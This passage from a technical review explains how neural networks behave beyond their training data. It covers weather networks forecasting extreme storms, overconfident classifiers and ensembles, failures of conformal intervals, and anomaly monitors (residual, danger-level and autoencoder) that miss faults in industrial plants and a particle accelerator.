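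The review describes a cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022, when the temperature fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, neural networks predicted the front's timing and location better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the networks did not reproduce the sharp drop in temperature. One suggested explanation for both results is that the networks had learned how a typical front behaves.

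### Cyclones stronger than any in training

Researchers can run a cleaner test by removing extreme events from the training data and comparing two versions of the same network, one trained with those events and one without. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an earlier weather network, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

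Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. Sun and colleagues removed every training example with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, roughly equivalent to removing all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. Because this removed a quarter of the data, they trained another version of the model with a quarter of the examples removed at random but all the strong cyclones kept. Two further versions lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. They trained each version five times from different starting weights and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa.

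| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| All data | fairly good, though usually too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong cyclones kept | about the same |
| All strong tropical cyclones removed | pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed from one ocean basin | in that basin, much better than with all of them removed, but usually worse than with all data |

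When the version trained without strong cyclones started from a weak storm, it predicted some strengthening for about a day. The predicted strengthening slowed sharply as the real storm reached 988 hPa. When this version started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the rollout had become unstable and was about to break down.

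This is stronger evidence for a soft cap than the comparison with HRES. All the versions had the same architecture, training method, resolution and reference data, and the random-removal version rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause, so the missing storms must explain the difference. The versions were about equally accurate on ordinary weather and cyclone paths, so standard tests would not have revealed the problem.

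The experiment covers one network and one kind of event, and the test storms were much stronger than the strongest training storms, which were around Category 2. Sun and colleagues expect other weather networks to have the same limitation because those networks learn in a similar way, but the team did not test any.

### The Dubai rainfall of 2024

In April 2024, a storm dropped 60 mm of rain on Dubai in twelve hours, averaged over a box 100 km on each side. The highest such value there in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's neural model, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, and that GraphCast predicted more than 40 mm eight days ahead.

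Fuxi predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead, but 44 mm one day ahead. A fixed local cap cannot explain the low five-day forecast, because the one-day forecast was well above 33 mm. Sun and colleagues mainly blame smoothing, which is particularly strong in Fuxi's longer forecasts.

A network could have predicted this storm by extrapolating from weaker storms near Dubai or by applying what it had learned from equally strong storms elsewhere. Sun and colleagues call the second method translocation. The training data contain many similar storms between 20°N and 50°N with at least as much rain, up to 126 mm in twelve hours.

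To test whether GraphCast's forecast of the 2024 Dubai storm relied on storms elsewhere, Sun and colleagues trained the model further on altered data. They capped rainfall at 30 mm in similar storms outside Dubai and left the Dubai data unchanged. GraphCast's rainfall forecast for the 2024 storm fell to just above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly. Sun and colleagues conclude that the original forecast did rely on storms elsewhere.

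The experiment shows that rainfall data from other regions affected the forecast for Dubai. But it does not fully rule out extrapolation, because the altered data taught the network a false limit by pairing the winds and humidity of strong storms with only 30 mm of rain. Even a network able to extrapolate from weaker storms would probably have predicted less rain after such training. The cyclone experiment avoids this problem because it removed the strong storms altogether.

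The University of Chicago publicized the work in October 2026. The Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's title, *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events by Learning from Other Regions*, ends with an important condition.

### New to one place or new to the whole dataset

The training data included storms like the Dubai storm, though not in Dubai. One version of FourCastNet was trained without strong cyclones, so its training data had no Category 5 cyclones from any region. This largely explains why the two results differ. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the network could still learn from those in other basins, and its forecasts in that basin were much better.

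The three large comparisons define records locally, so a temperature that breaks a record in Siberia may be common in Texas. The results therefore do not show how well the newer ensembles, which succeeded on local records, or GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, which failed on them, would predict events stronger than any in the whole dataset. The three networks' failures do suggest that examples from other regions are not always enough for a network to predict a local record, unless smoothing and the choice of reference data account for most of the errors.

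A model trained on an extreme value in one kind of storm may still fail to predict it in another. The FourCastNet version trained without strong tropical cyclones had many storms from outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa in its training data, but they did not help. Those storms get their energy in a different way, and their winds are less closely related to their central pressure. For the Dubai storm, the northward wind and the humidity were each within the local range. Their combination was new there, like the hot, windy day in the fire example, but it had occurred in similar storms elsewhere.

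A model can forecast an extreme event poorly even when its training data include similar, stronger events. Sun and colleagues examined five storms from 2020 to 2023 that brought about 90 to 100 mm of rain in twelve hours. Five days ahead, GraphCast predicted peaks of only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the rarity of such storms and partly to spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail. But they chose these storms because the rainfall had turned out to be extreme, so even a forecast that correctly gave the average of the possible outcomes would have been too low.

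Some changes have no equivalent in the training data. *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026) describes a project that tests neural models of the atmosphere trained on ERA5. The models work well for short forecasts, but when researchers raise ocean temperatures uniformly, the models' responses vary widely and are mostly unreliable. Gavin attributes this to the models learning from ordinary weather that conditions usually stay much as they were a few hours earlier. If the ocean suddenly becomes warmer, such a model will keep the air close to its previous temperature, whereas a physics-based model will warm it.

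## Why a network can be confident far from its data

Many predictors output a confidence with each prediction, such as a probability or a range of likely values. This confidence should fall as the input moves away from the training data, but the same network usually produces both the prediction and the confidence, so both depend on how the network happens to extrapolate.

### Error, uncertainty and unfamiliarity

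Being wrong, reporting high uncertainty and receiving an unfamiliar input often go together, but any of them can occur without the others.

| Predictor and input | Unfamiliar input? | Wrong prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network that has learned the absolute value of x between −3 and 3, at x = 100 | yes | no |
| ReLU network trained on x² between 0 and 3, at x = 100 | yes | yes |
| Electricity predictor trained before heat pumps became common, on a day at 0 °C | no | yes |

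An uncertainty method could give a wide or a narrow range in any of these cases. A warning based only on how unfamiliar the input is would be a false alarm in the first case and would miss the error in the third.

### Softmax and growing confidence

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into categories. It computes a score s for each of K categories, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

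pₖ = e^(sₖ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)).

A classifier's confidence is the largest probability it assigns to any category. With two categories, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the first category's score minus the second's.

Suppose a network scores two categories, and the first score exceeds the second by d = 0.5x. Softmax then gives the first category a confidence of 0.73 at x = 2 and 0.99995 at x = 20. If the training data end at x = 4, they contain no evidence that the first category is almost certain at x = 20. The confidence is that high because the score difference keeps growing linearly beyond the data, reaching 10 at x = 20.

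Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU classifiers generally become confident far from their training data. Multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger factor brings the confidence closer to 1. Far enough out, every class score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-rising score and the others grows without limit.

The theorem requires a piecewise linear network in which no two categories have identical input weights in the same linear region. If two did, their scores would stay a fixed distance apart throughout that region. This is a mild condition for a trained network. A more important restriction is that the inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly cover images. It also does not establish how far from the data an input must be before the confidence becomes extreme.

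Classifiers can be overconfident about unfamiliar images. Valdenegro-Toro describes a network trained on handwritten digits that had very low uncertainty for some pictures of clothing. On average, though, classifiers tend to be less confident about unfamiliar images, which is consistent with the tendency of network predictions to revert to a constant.

Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all the scores by a constant. Dividing by 5 lowers the confidence at x = 20 to 0.88, but the confidence is back at 0.99995 by x = 100. Rejecting low-confidence predictions doesn't help either, because the predictions far from the training data have high confidence.

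A radial basis function network can avoid the problem. Each of its scores is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every score approaches zero, and each of the K categories gets a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues also trained ordinary image networks to have low confidence on noise, which lowered the networks' confidence on unrelated pictures too.

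*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the theory to inputs in which only one variable becomes extreme, and to other measures of uncertainty, including disagreement between several networks. If every input variable affects every score, these measures settle at a fixed level as that one variable grows. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that the measures cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, because they cannot keep rising with distance. This conclusion goes slightly beyond the theorem, which leaves open whether the fixed level is high enough to trigger a warning.

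### Uncertain weights

A Bayesian network replaces each weight, or at least some of them, with a distribution of plausible values and averages the resulting probabilities. If the score difference has mean m and variance v, the probability of the first category is approximately

1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), with z = m / √(1 + πv/8).

In the two-category example, suppose the weight has mean 0.5 and standard deviation s. Then m = 0.5x and v = s²x². For large x, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow in proportion to x, so z approaches a constant.

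| Standard deviation of the weight | Confidence at x = 2 | At x = 20 | Limit for very large x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary network) | 0.73 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) uses this approximation to prove that two-category ReLU classifiers have such a limit when the weights follow a bell-curve distribution. The result holds even if only the last layer's weights follow this distribution. The limit can still be high, as the table shows.

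The Bayesian treatment also leaves the predicted category unchanged. If the correct category switches at x = 10, the Bayesian versions in the table still predict the wrong one at x = 20, with a confidence of 0.83 or 0.95 instead of 0.99995.

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same researchers remove the remaining overconfidence by adding the effect of infinitely many ReLU units spread across the input space. The variance then grows with the cube of the distance from the data, so z approaches zero and the confidence approaches 1/K. The average score doesn't change, so any error in that score remains.

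Even a variance that grows with the cube of x would not be enough for the network trained on x². The standard deviation would grow as x^1.5, while the error of a straight-line continuation grows as x², so an interval of any fixed number of standard deviations would eventually be too narrow to contain the right answer.

### When several networks agree

A popular way to estimate uncertainty in regression, the prediction of a quantity, is to train several networks from different random starting weights and measure how much their predictions disagree. Suppose five ReLU networks are fitted to x² on data that ends at x = 3, where all five predict 9 and their slopes are 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2.

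| x | Predictions | Spread | x² | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.8 to 14.2 | 0.4 | 16 | 2 |
| 10 | 42.6 to 45.4 | 2.8 | 100 | 56 |
| 100 | 475 to 513 | 39 | 10,000 | 9,506 |

The spread among the five networks' predictions grows with x, so it gives some warning. But as a fraction of the error, the spread is only 0.4/(x − 2), which is 20% at x = 4 and 0.4% at x = 100. The spread does not measure error that all the networks share, and they share an error here because the same data, activation function and training method lead each of them to a straight line.

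A more varied ensemble would give a stronger warning. The GELU and sigmoid networks fitted to x² earlier both predicted values that were far too low at x = 200, but the two values were so different that the disagreement would have been obvious.

Rocha and colleagues measured the effect of shared errors using a target that falls with the square of the distance from the origin. Beyond the training data, the members of an ordinary ReLU ensemble disagreed by only 9% of the ensemble's error.

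Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble can even shrink as their error grows. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested networks that predict the energy of carbon atoms from their arrangement. They built ensembles of 100 networks in four ways: resampling the training data, changing the starting weights, randomly switching off units, and saving one network at different stages of training. On held-out data, the average disagreement was similar in size to the average error.

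In tests on graphene, graphite and diamond compressed and stretched beyond the conditions in the training data, disagreement among the networks in an ensemble rose at first, but more slowly than the error. It then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. At extreme compression, an ensemble could therefore look about as certain as it did on arrangements of atoms like those in its training data.

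The networks used tanh units, which level off for extreme inputs and could make the predictions more alike. However, Kurniawan and colleagues found that the units in the last hidden layer had also levelled off for some familiar arrangements, so this does not fully explain the overconfidence. SchNet, a different kind of network, was also overconfident. Switching off more units increased the disagreement between predictions, but at a rate of 80% the networks could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve.

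### Why conformal intervals lose their guarantee

Conformal prediction adds an interval with a guarantee to any predictor. In its simplest form, one holds back some examples with known answers, called the calibration set, and records the size of the residual on each. With 99 calibration examples and a target of 95%, the interval is the prediction plus or minus the 95th smallest of these sizes.

The guarantee requires the new example to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of the 100 examples is equally likely. The new residual is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being small enough for the interval to contain the right answer. This holds no matter how poor the predictor is, because larger errors widen the interval.

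The three-unit network for x² has errors of at most 0.25 between 0 and 3. If the calibration examples come from that range, the interval at x = 10 is roughly 43.75 to 44.25, but the right answer is 100. The residual of 56 comes from outside the calibration range, so its rank among the calibration residuals is no longer random.

One remedy is to give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) shows that this restores the coverage guarantee if the relationship between inputs and answers stays the same and one knows how much more or less common each input has become. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also uses new inputs without known answers to choose the weights. But weighting can only use residuals already in the calibration set, so if none exceeds 0.25, no weighting gives a finite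 interval wide enough to allow for an error of 56.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives an upper bound on the loss of coverage (the share of true answers that fall inside the predicted intervals) that depends on how much the new data differ from the calibration data. When the two do not overlap at all, the bound is too loose to be useful.

### Tests of uncertainty in regression

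*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with a target coverage of 95%. In the hardest test for five of the datasets, one input variable was always above its training range. For example, the methods learned from concrete up to 28 days old and then predicted the strength of older concrete. The other two datasets involved a new type of engine fault and a change from autumn to winter in air-quality sensor readings.

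The table gives averages over the seven datasets for six of the methods. It gives interval width as a share of the quantity's full range. The weighted method's figures for the hardest test come only from the four datasets where it gave any intervals. A Gaussian process is an older method whose intervals widen with distance from the training examples.

| Method | Coverage on familiar data | Coverage in the hardest test | Width in the hardest test |
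|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 70% | 56% |
| Gaussian process with conformal calibration | 96% | 75% | 67% |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 54% | 29% |
| Ensemble of five neural networks | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| Simple conformal intervals | 96% | 48% | 22% |
| Weighted conformal intervals | 96% | 88% of the points answered | 36% |

On the five out-of-range datasets, the 11 methods that always gave an interval averaged 46% coverage. Individual results ranged from 0% to 100%, and high coverage did not always make the intervals useful. With one standard setting, the Gaussian process covered every test point for a ship's gas turbine, but its intervals were twice as wide as the full range of the quantity being predicted.

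The weighted conformal method gave no interval for 98% of the out-of-range points. Lawal and colleagues consider this appropriate because the calibration data contain no information about errors there. The few intervals it did give were not always reliable. It gave intervals for 3% of the concrete cases, about eight per run, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

The ensemble's intervals were too narrow, but they tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across datasets. This is more encouraging than the carbon results, perhaps because most of these tests didn't go as far beyond the data. Multiplying the widths by a constant might therefore restore coverage, but choosing the constant would require known answers from the new region.

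Tuning the methods on familiar data did not solve the problem. Improvements on validation data were almost uncorrelated (0.04) with improvements in the hardest test. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) illustrates why with a one-variable example. Four methods worked similarly well inside the training interval but gave visibly different uncertainties outside it, where the data no longer determine most of the result and it depends mainly on each method's own assumptions.

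### Far away but answerable

Distance scores measure how far an input is from the training data, for instance from the nearest training example, without relying on the predictor's output. Density scores estimate how common similar inputs were in training. A density model can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, and Hein and colleagues cite cases in which such models assigned high densities to images unlike their training data.

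Even an accurate distance score measures only how unfamiliar an input is. Rocha and colleagues show this limit with a radial chirp, the function sin(x² + y²), whose waves get closer together farther from the origin. They trained networks on 1,200 points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin and tested them at distances of 2.2 to 4.

Let u = x² + y². Training covers values of u from 1 to 4.84, and the test covers 4.84 to 16. Because sin(u) repeats every 2π, or about 6.28, some test points have the same answer as a training point. At a distance of 3 from the origin, for example, u is 9, and sin(9) equals sin(2.72), which is within the training data. At a distance of 2.5, u is 6.25, which has no such match. 56.3% of the test points had a match, so anyone who knew the period could answer them.

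An ensemble of six networks had a typical error of 4.43 on the answerable points, although the true values all lie between −1 and 1. The disagreement among the networks was only 23% of that error. On the other points, the typical error was 4.21 and the disagreement was 24% of it.

The answerable points were also further from the training data, at 1.16 on average compared with 0.82 for the unanswerable points. A randomly chosen answerable point had a higher distance score than a randomly chosen unanswerable one 69% of the time, and a higher disagreement score 67% of the time. Using high values of either score to flag unanswerable points would therefore have done worse than chance.

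The 69% partly reflects where the test stopped. The answerable points form rings, and the outermost ring in the test happened to be answerable. If the test had stopped at a distance of 3.68 instead of 4, the same geometry would have given about 50%, the same as guessing.

### Does the result apply to real predictors?

Which test points can be answered depends on what one already knows. The training data cover only 61% of one period, so they never show the function repeating. On their own, they give no firm basis for answering any test point. Rocha and colleagues recovered the exact formula by searching combinations of mathematical operations, including the sine. Someone who knows the whole formula can answer every test point, not just 56.3% of them.

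The experiment also does not show that distance is a bad warning about the network's own errors. The ensemble was badly wrong on both groups of points, and slightly worse on the answerable ones, which were more distant. It would have been right to reject all of its predictions. The distance score was misleading only about whether another method could have answered.

That distinction matters outside artificial tasks. Tides and seasons repeat, so a method that includes the right period can easily handle a date far beyond the record. GraphCast forecast the 2024 Dubai storm fairly well, even though a distance score based only on the city's rainfall history would have flagged the forecast.

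The exact reversal is probably less common, because it requires answerable regions beyond unanswerable ones, and few physical quantities follow a short, noise-free formula. In the engineering tests, ensemble disagreement usually rose with error, though the tests did not measure which points another method could have answered.

Distance scores can also miss errors on familiar inputs. For the air-quality sensor that Lawal and colleagues tested, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the training range of any one input. But the season and the sensor's ageing had changed the relationship between its readings and the true carbon monoxide level. The Gaussian process's coverage fell to between 69% and 74% in each month from December to March, but a box test would have accepted nearly all of those readings.

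## How extrapolation makes monitoring systems miss faults

Many monitoring systems use a neural network to judge whether a machine or plant is running normally. Engineers usually train the network only on normal data, because faults are rare and varied. A fault can push the inputs outside the training range, and whether the alarm sounds then depends on how the network extrapolates.

Three designs of monitoring system are common. A residual monitor raises an alarm when a reading differs too much from the network's forecast. A danger-level monitor raises one when the forecast itself passes a fixed limit, and a reconstruction monitor raises one when the network cannot copy its input accurately. Each design gives some abnormal inputs a normal score.

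### A forecast that is as wrong as the fault

A residual is the observed value minus the predicted one. In the algae pond, a surge to 120 kg led the network to forecast 140 kg for the next day, although a healthy pond would hold 108 kg. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the residual exceeds 10 kg in either direction. A reading of 108 kg from a healthy pond has a residual of −32 kg and sets off the alarm. If a faulty sensor reads 140 kg, the residual is zero and no alarm sounds.

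More generally, let h be the healthy value, d the error of the forecast and q the amount that a fault adds to the reading. Then

residual = (h + q) − (h + d) = q − d.

With an accurate forecast, the monitor misses only faults that add or remove up to 10 kg. When the forecast is 32 kg too high (d = 32), it misses faults that add between 22 and 42 kg. The range of missed faults is still 20 kg wide, but it now covers large faults instead of small ones.

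False alarms can also lead operators to set a threshold that misses faults. This network's error exceeds 10 kg whenever the pond holds more than about 85 kg, so the alarm would sound every day at the pond's resting level of 100 kg. If operators raised the threshold to 40 kg to stop it, any reading from 100 to 180 kg after the surge would pass as normal.

Poor extrapolation can also help a residual monitor. *Damage detection in operational wind turbine blades using a new approach* (2021) describes a turbine on which one blade became damaged in its seventh year. A Gaussian process predicted the blades' vibration frequencies. As the damage grew, the model's inputs moved away from the training data, its predictions got worse and the residuals increased, which revealed the damage. This works only if the predictions do not shift in the same direction as the measurements. A harmless change that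 moved the inputs just as far could also have raised an alarm.

### Faults that develop slowly

Slow faults are hard to detect because the faulty readings become inputs to the next forecast. Suppose a sensor's error grows by r each day, and the forecast is accurate except that it rises by s for every unit of error in the latest reading. After n days the latest reading is too high by rn, so the next forecast is too high by s · rn. The next reading is too high by r(n + 1), and the residual is

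r(n + 1) − s · rn = r + (1 − s)rn.

Suppose a sensor drifts by 2 kg a day and the alarm threshold is 10 kg. If s is 0.5, the alarm sounds after about nine days, when the sensor is off by 20 kg. If s is 0.8, it sounds after about three weeks, when the sensor is off by more than 40 kg. If s is 1, the residual stays at 2 kg and the alarm never sounds.

Tests on real equipment have found this weakness. SWaT is a small, fully working water purification plant in Singapore, built for security research. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) reports that a neural network trained on a week of the plant's normal operation had difficulty detecting gradual changes in sensor values. A one-class support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around the normal data, had the same difficulty, so forecasting cannot be the only cause.

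Kim, Yun and Kim (2019), in *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks*, built a residual monitor for the same plant. Their networks forecast the plant's sensor, valve and pump readings one second ahead. The monitor detected 29 of 36 staged attacks, and most of the seven it missed had little or no physical effect.

Another, more worrying attack set a sensor to 16, although its value stays below 15 in normal operation. A fixed limit at 15 would have caught the attack, but the monitor rated it at 15–20%, below the alarm level of 30%, because the forecast errors were too small.

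The design probably explains this. Kim and colleagues gave the final stage of each network the preceding nine seconds of readings to make the forecasts more accurate, so once the sensor had been at 16 for nine seconds, a forecast close to 16 would have been easy to make. The next attack set the same sensor to 255, and the monitor detected it.

Most of the false alarms came from one stage of the plant, where a pump never changed state in the training data. Any change was therefore outside the training range, and Kim and colleagues suspect that the network treated every change as an attack.

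### A residual monitor for a particle accelerator

SuperKEKB, an electron–positron collider in Japan, sometimes loses much of its beam within tens of microseconds. These losses have damaged equipment, including the innermost detector. Existing sensors mostly react after the loss has begun, and dumping the beam safely takes another 20 to 30 microseconds.

The particles travel in bunches, which often start to oscillate before they are lost. *Anomaly Detection in Bunch Oscillations for Early Warning of Sudden Beam Loss* (Haigh, Horak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an LSTM could use these oscillations to warn of a loss. The LSTM forecasts the position of the next bunch from those of the previous 3,000, which cover slightly more than one turn of the ring. It was trained only on data from more than 30 turns before each loss, when the beam was usually quiet.

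The anomaly score takes four steps:

1. Divide the size of each residual by that channel's standard deviation in training.
2. Replace any result above 30 with 30.
3. Combine the results of the six position channels, for example by taking the largest.
4. Average over the last 500 bunches.

The alarm threshold is the mean score on quiet beam plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

The LSTM's limited output is an advantage in this design. If no forecast can exceed C in size, a reading y has a residual of at least |y| − C, so the residual must grow once the oscillation is large enough. The cap of 30 in the second step discards some of this information. A single bunch can raise the average by at most 30/500, or 0.06, however far it strays. This prevents false alarms from isolated bad readings, but a very brief disturbance of any size may not trigger the alarm.

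Haigh and colleagues tested the monitor on recordings of 173 losses that they had not used for training or calibration. In 86–90% of them, depending on the random starting weights, it triggered before a reference detector based on lost charge, with one false alarm. It was at least 28 microseconds earlier in only 29–32% of them, and dumping the beam can take up to roughly that long. A much simpler detector, which tracks how much the bunch positions vary, was early in 86% of cases but had eight false alarms.

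These counts don't give a false-alarm rate. Each recording covers about 100 turns, or one millisecond, so all 173 together cover less than a fifth of a second of beam. Haigh and colleagues therefore propose running the detectors alongside the existing system and logging their alarms without acting on them.

Detectors that used raw amplitudes did much worse when their 2024 settings were applied to recordings from 2025 and 2026, when some channels had become up to three times noisier. One such detector, a Kalman filter, was early in only 35% of the new events, compared with 75% in the 2024 test. A network whose inputs were divided by their own recent average was still early in 75–84% of the new events.

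That division makes a monitor less sensitive to slow growth. The method compares the average amplitude over the last turn with the average over the last ten. If the amplitude grows by 5% every turn, the ratio stays at about 1.23, even after the oscillation has become a hundred times larger.

If the LSTM missed an oscillation, SuperKEKB's existing charge-based sensors would still trigger a beam dump, only later. That is a good reason to add such a network to an existing alarm rather than replace the alarm.

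### A forecast that cannot reach the danger level

A danger-level monitor has the advantage of warning before the event. But the three-cell LSTM described earlier cannot output more than 10, so if a monitor used it with a danger level of 12, no input would ever trigger the alarm.

A network may never predict a danger level even if that level is below its ceiling. The Swiss flood networks had an average ceiling of 73 mm a day, calculated from their output weights, but their highest prediction was 60 mm, even for unrealistically large amounts of rain. An alarm set at 65 mm would not have gone off in any of those tests, although the calculated ceiling would suggest that it could.

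Lowering the danger level makes an alarm possible but also causes more false alarms. It also doesn't help distinguish a large event from an extreme one. If the three-cell network predicts 8 for a moderate flood, its prediction for any worse flood can be less than two units higher.

A monitor can also raise the alarm too late when its network's output has no upper bound. Beyond its training range, the three-unit ReLU network for x² predicts 5x − 6. If the danger level is 60, the true value passes it at x ≈ 7.7, but the prediction doesn't reach it until x = 13.2, so the monitor misses every dangerous input in between.

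A residual monitor that used the same three-cell LSTM would detect a flow of 50, because the residual would be at least 40. However, it would do so only after the flow was measured, which may be too late to evacuate anyone.

### How an autoencoder can copy absurd inputs

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder compresses the n input values into a code of d numbers, with d usually smaller than n, and a decoder rebuilds the n values from the code. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the input and the copy. Using this error to detect faults relies on the assumption that a network trained on normal data will copy abnormal data badly.

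*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that this assumption can fail completely. Bouman and Heskes start with an autoencoder that has no activation functions. When fully trained, it does the same thing as principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the d directions in which the data vary most.

Let V be a matrix whose d columns are these directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, and measure every input from the training mean. An input x, written as a row of numbers, has the code xV and the copy xVVᵀ. Now take any input of the form a = cVᵀ, where c is a row of d numbers. Because the columns of V are perpendicular and have length one, VᵀV is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The copy of a is therefore

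aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a.

The reconstruction error is exactly zero. The argument holds for *c* of any size, so *a* can be arbitrarily far from the training data.

Suppose all the normal data lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the code is a single number. The copy of (x₁, x₂) is then the closest point on the diagonal line, where both values equal the average of x₁ and x₂. The error is (x₁ − x₂)²/4.

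| Input | Copy | Reconstruction error | Distance to nearest normal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| (50, 50) | (50, 50) | 0 | 69.3 |
| (50, 0.5) | (25.25, 25.25) | 612.6 | 49.0 |

The point (50, 50) scores better than (0.5, 0.9), although it is far outside the range of the data. If the two values were the rescaled temperatures of two bearings on a shaft, a cooling failure that heated both equally would look normal.

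Adding a ReLU does not fully remove the problem. For the same data, an autoencoder with the code ReLU(x₁ + x₂) can output half the code for each value. It still copies (50, 50) perfectly, but it turns (−50, −50) into (0, 0), with an error of 2,500, so it misses out-of-range inputs in only one direction.

In a trained ReLU network, the copy will rarely rise at exactly the same rate as the input. Suppose that beyond (1, 1) each copied value rises by 0.99 for each unit rise in the input. At (21, 21) the copy is (20.8, 20.8) and the error is 0.04, the same as for (0.5, 0.9). The blind spot is then finite, but it extends about 20 times further than the data.

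### Experiments on points and digits

Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders on artificial two-dimensional data in three shapes: one cluster, two clusters and a noisy parabola. Each autoencoder compressed a point to one number. The researchers then mapped where the reconstruction error fell below 0.1.

With ReLU units and one cluster, the low-error area extended well beyond the data, and the error there was lower than in much of the area that the normal points occupied. On the parabola, the copies continued in straight lines past the ends of the curve, and the low-error areas were even larger. With two clusters, a low-error area also appeared between them.

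The sigmoid autoencoder did better. With one cluster of data, its low-error region ended where the data ended, because a network of sigmoid units cannot produce arbitrarily large outputs. But with two clusters, a band of low error lay between them, running across the line that joined them. Points in this band had lower error than many normal points.

The difference is more likely due to sigmoid units having a maximum output than to their smoothness, which is the explanation Bouman and Heskes give. They expect activation functions with a kink, like ReLU, to suffer most. But GELU is smooth and still continues in a straight line as ReLU does, so a GELU autoencoder should have the same problem far from the data.

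They also trained an autoencoder on pictures of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. Its code had only two numbers, so they could decode a whole grid of codes into pictures and test how well the network copied each one. In one area away from the codes of real digits, they found a picture that resembled none of the three. The network copied it with an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training picture was 8.47. Another autoencoder, trained on 0 and 1, copied a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for real digits.

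These pictures prove that the blind spots exist, but the researchers generated them with the autoencoder's own decoder, so they don't show how often a real fault would fall into one. Reproducing an unfamiliar input accurately is also not always a failure. For example, one low-error area with few training examples contained a 1 drawn at an unusual slant, which a good monitor should accept.

The failure is also inconsistent. Bouman and Heskes found no obvious blind spot with some random seeds and choices of normal digits, and some blind spots disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. Without examples of future faults, no one can be sure whether a given network has a blind spot. Someone who finds one can also exploit it.

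### Later results

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the digit experiment with the other seven digits as anomalies. It reports the AUC, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal example. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The original autoencoder reached 0.866. Expanding the code from two numbers to nine raised this to 0.893, and the paper's full method reached 0.929.

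Their explanation is that the autoencoder can copy too wide a range of inputs. In the fire example, every training day was either calm or cool. If a linear autoencoder copies both a hot, calm day and a cool, windy one perfectly, it must also copy their combination, a hot, windy day. A nonlinear network could copy only the two normal kinds of day, but training on normal data does not force it to. Similarly, the autoencoder copied the digit 1 well, although 1 was not among the normal digits.

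One remedy adds small disturbances to normal examples and penalizes the network for reproducing those disturbances. The proven guarantee covers only inputs near the disturbances used in training, so the network could still miss faults far from them.

Yamaç and colleagues also tested a variational autoencoder, which keeps its codes close to a bell-curve distribution, on photographs. It reproduced heavily blurred photographs with roughly a ninth of the squared error it made on sharp ones. Across seven blur tests its AUC was 0.133, far worse than guessing. If an inspection camera went out of focus, the monitor could therefore rate its images as more normal than before.

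Simple inputs seem to cause similar trouble in a wearable robot. *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (2025) reports that reconstruction error worked poorly for recognizing unfamiliar movements, probably because many of them involved standing still, which is easy to reconstruct.

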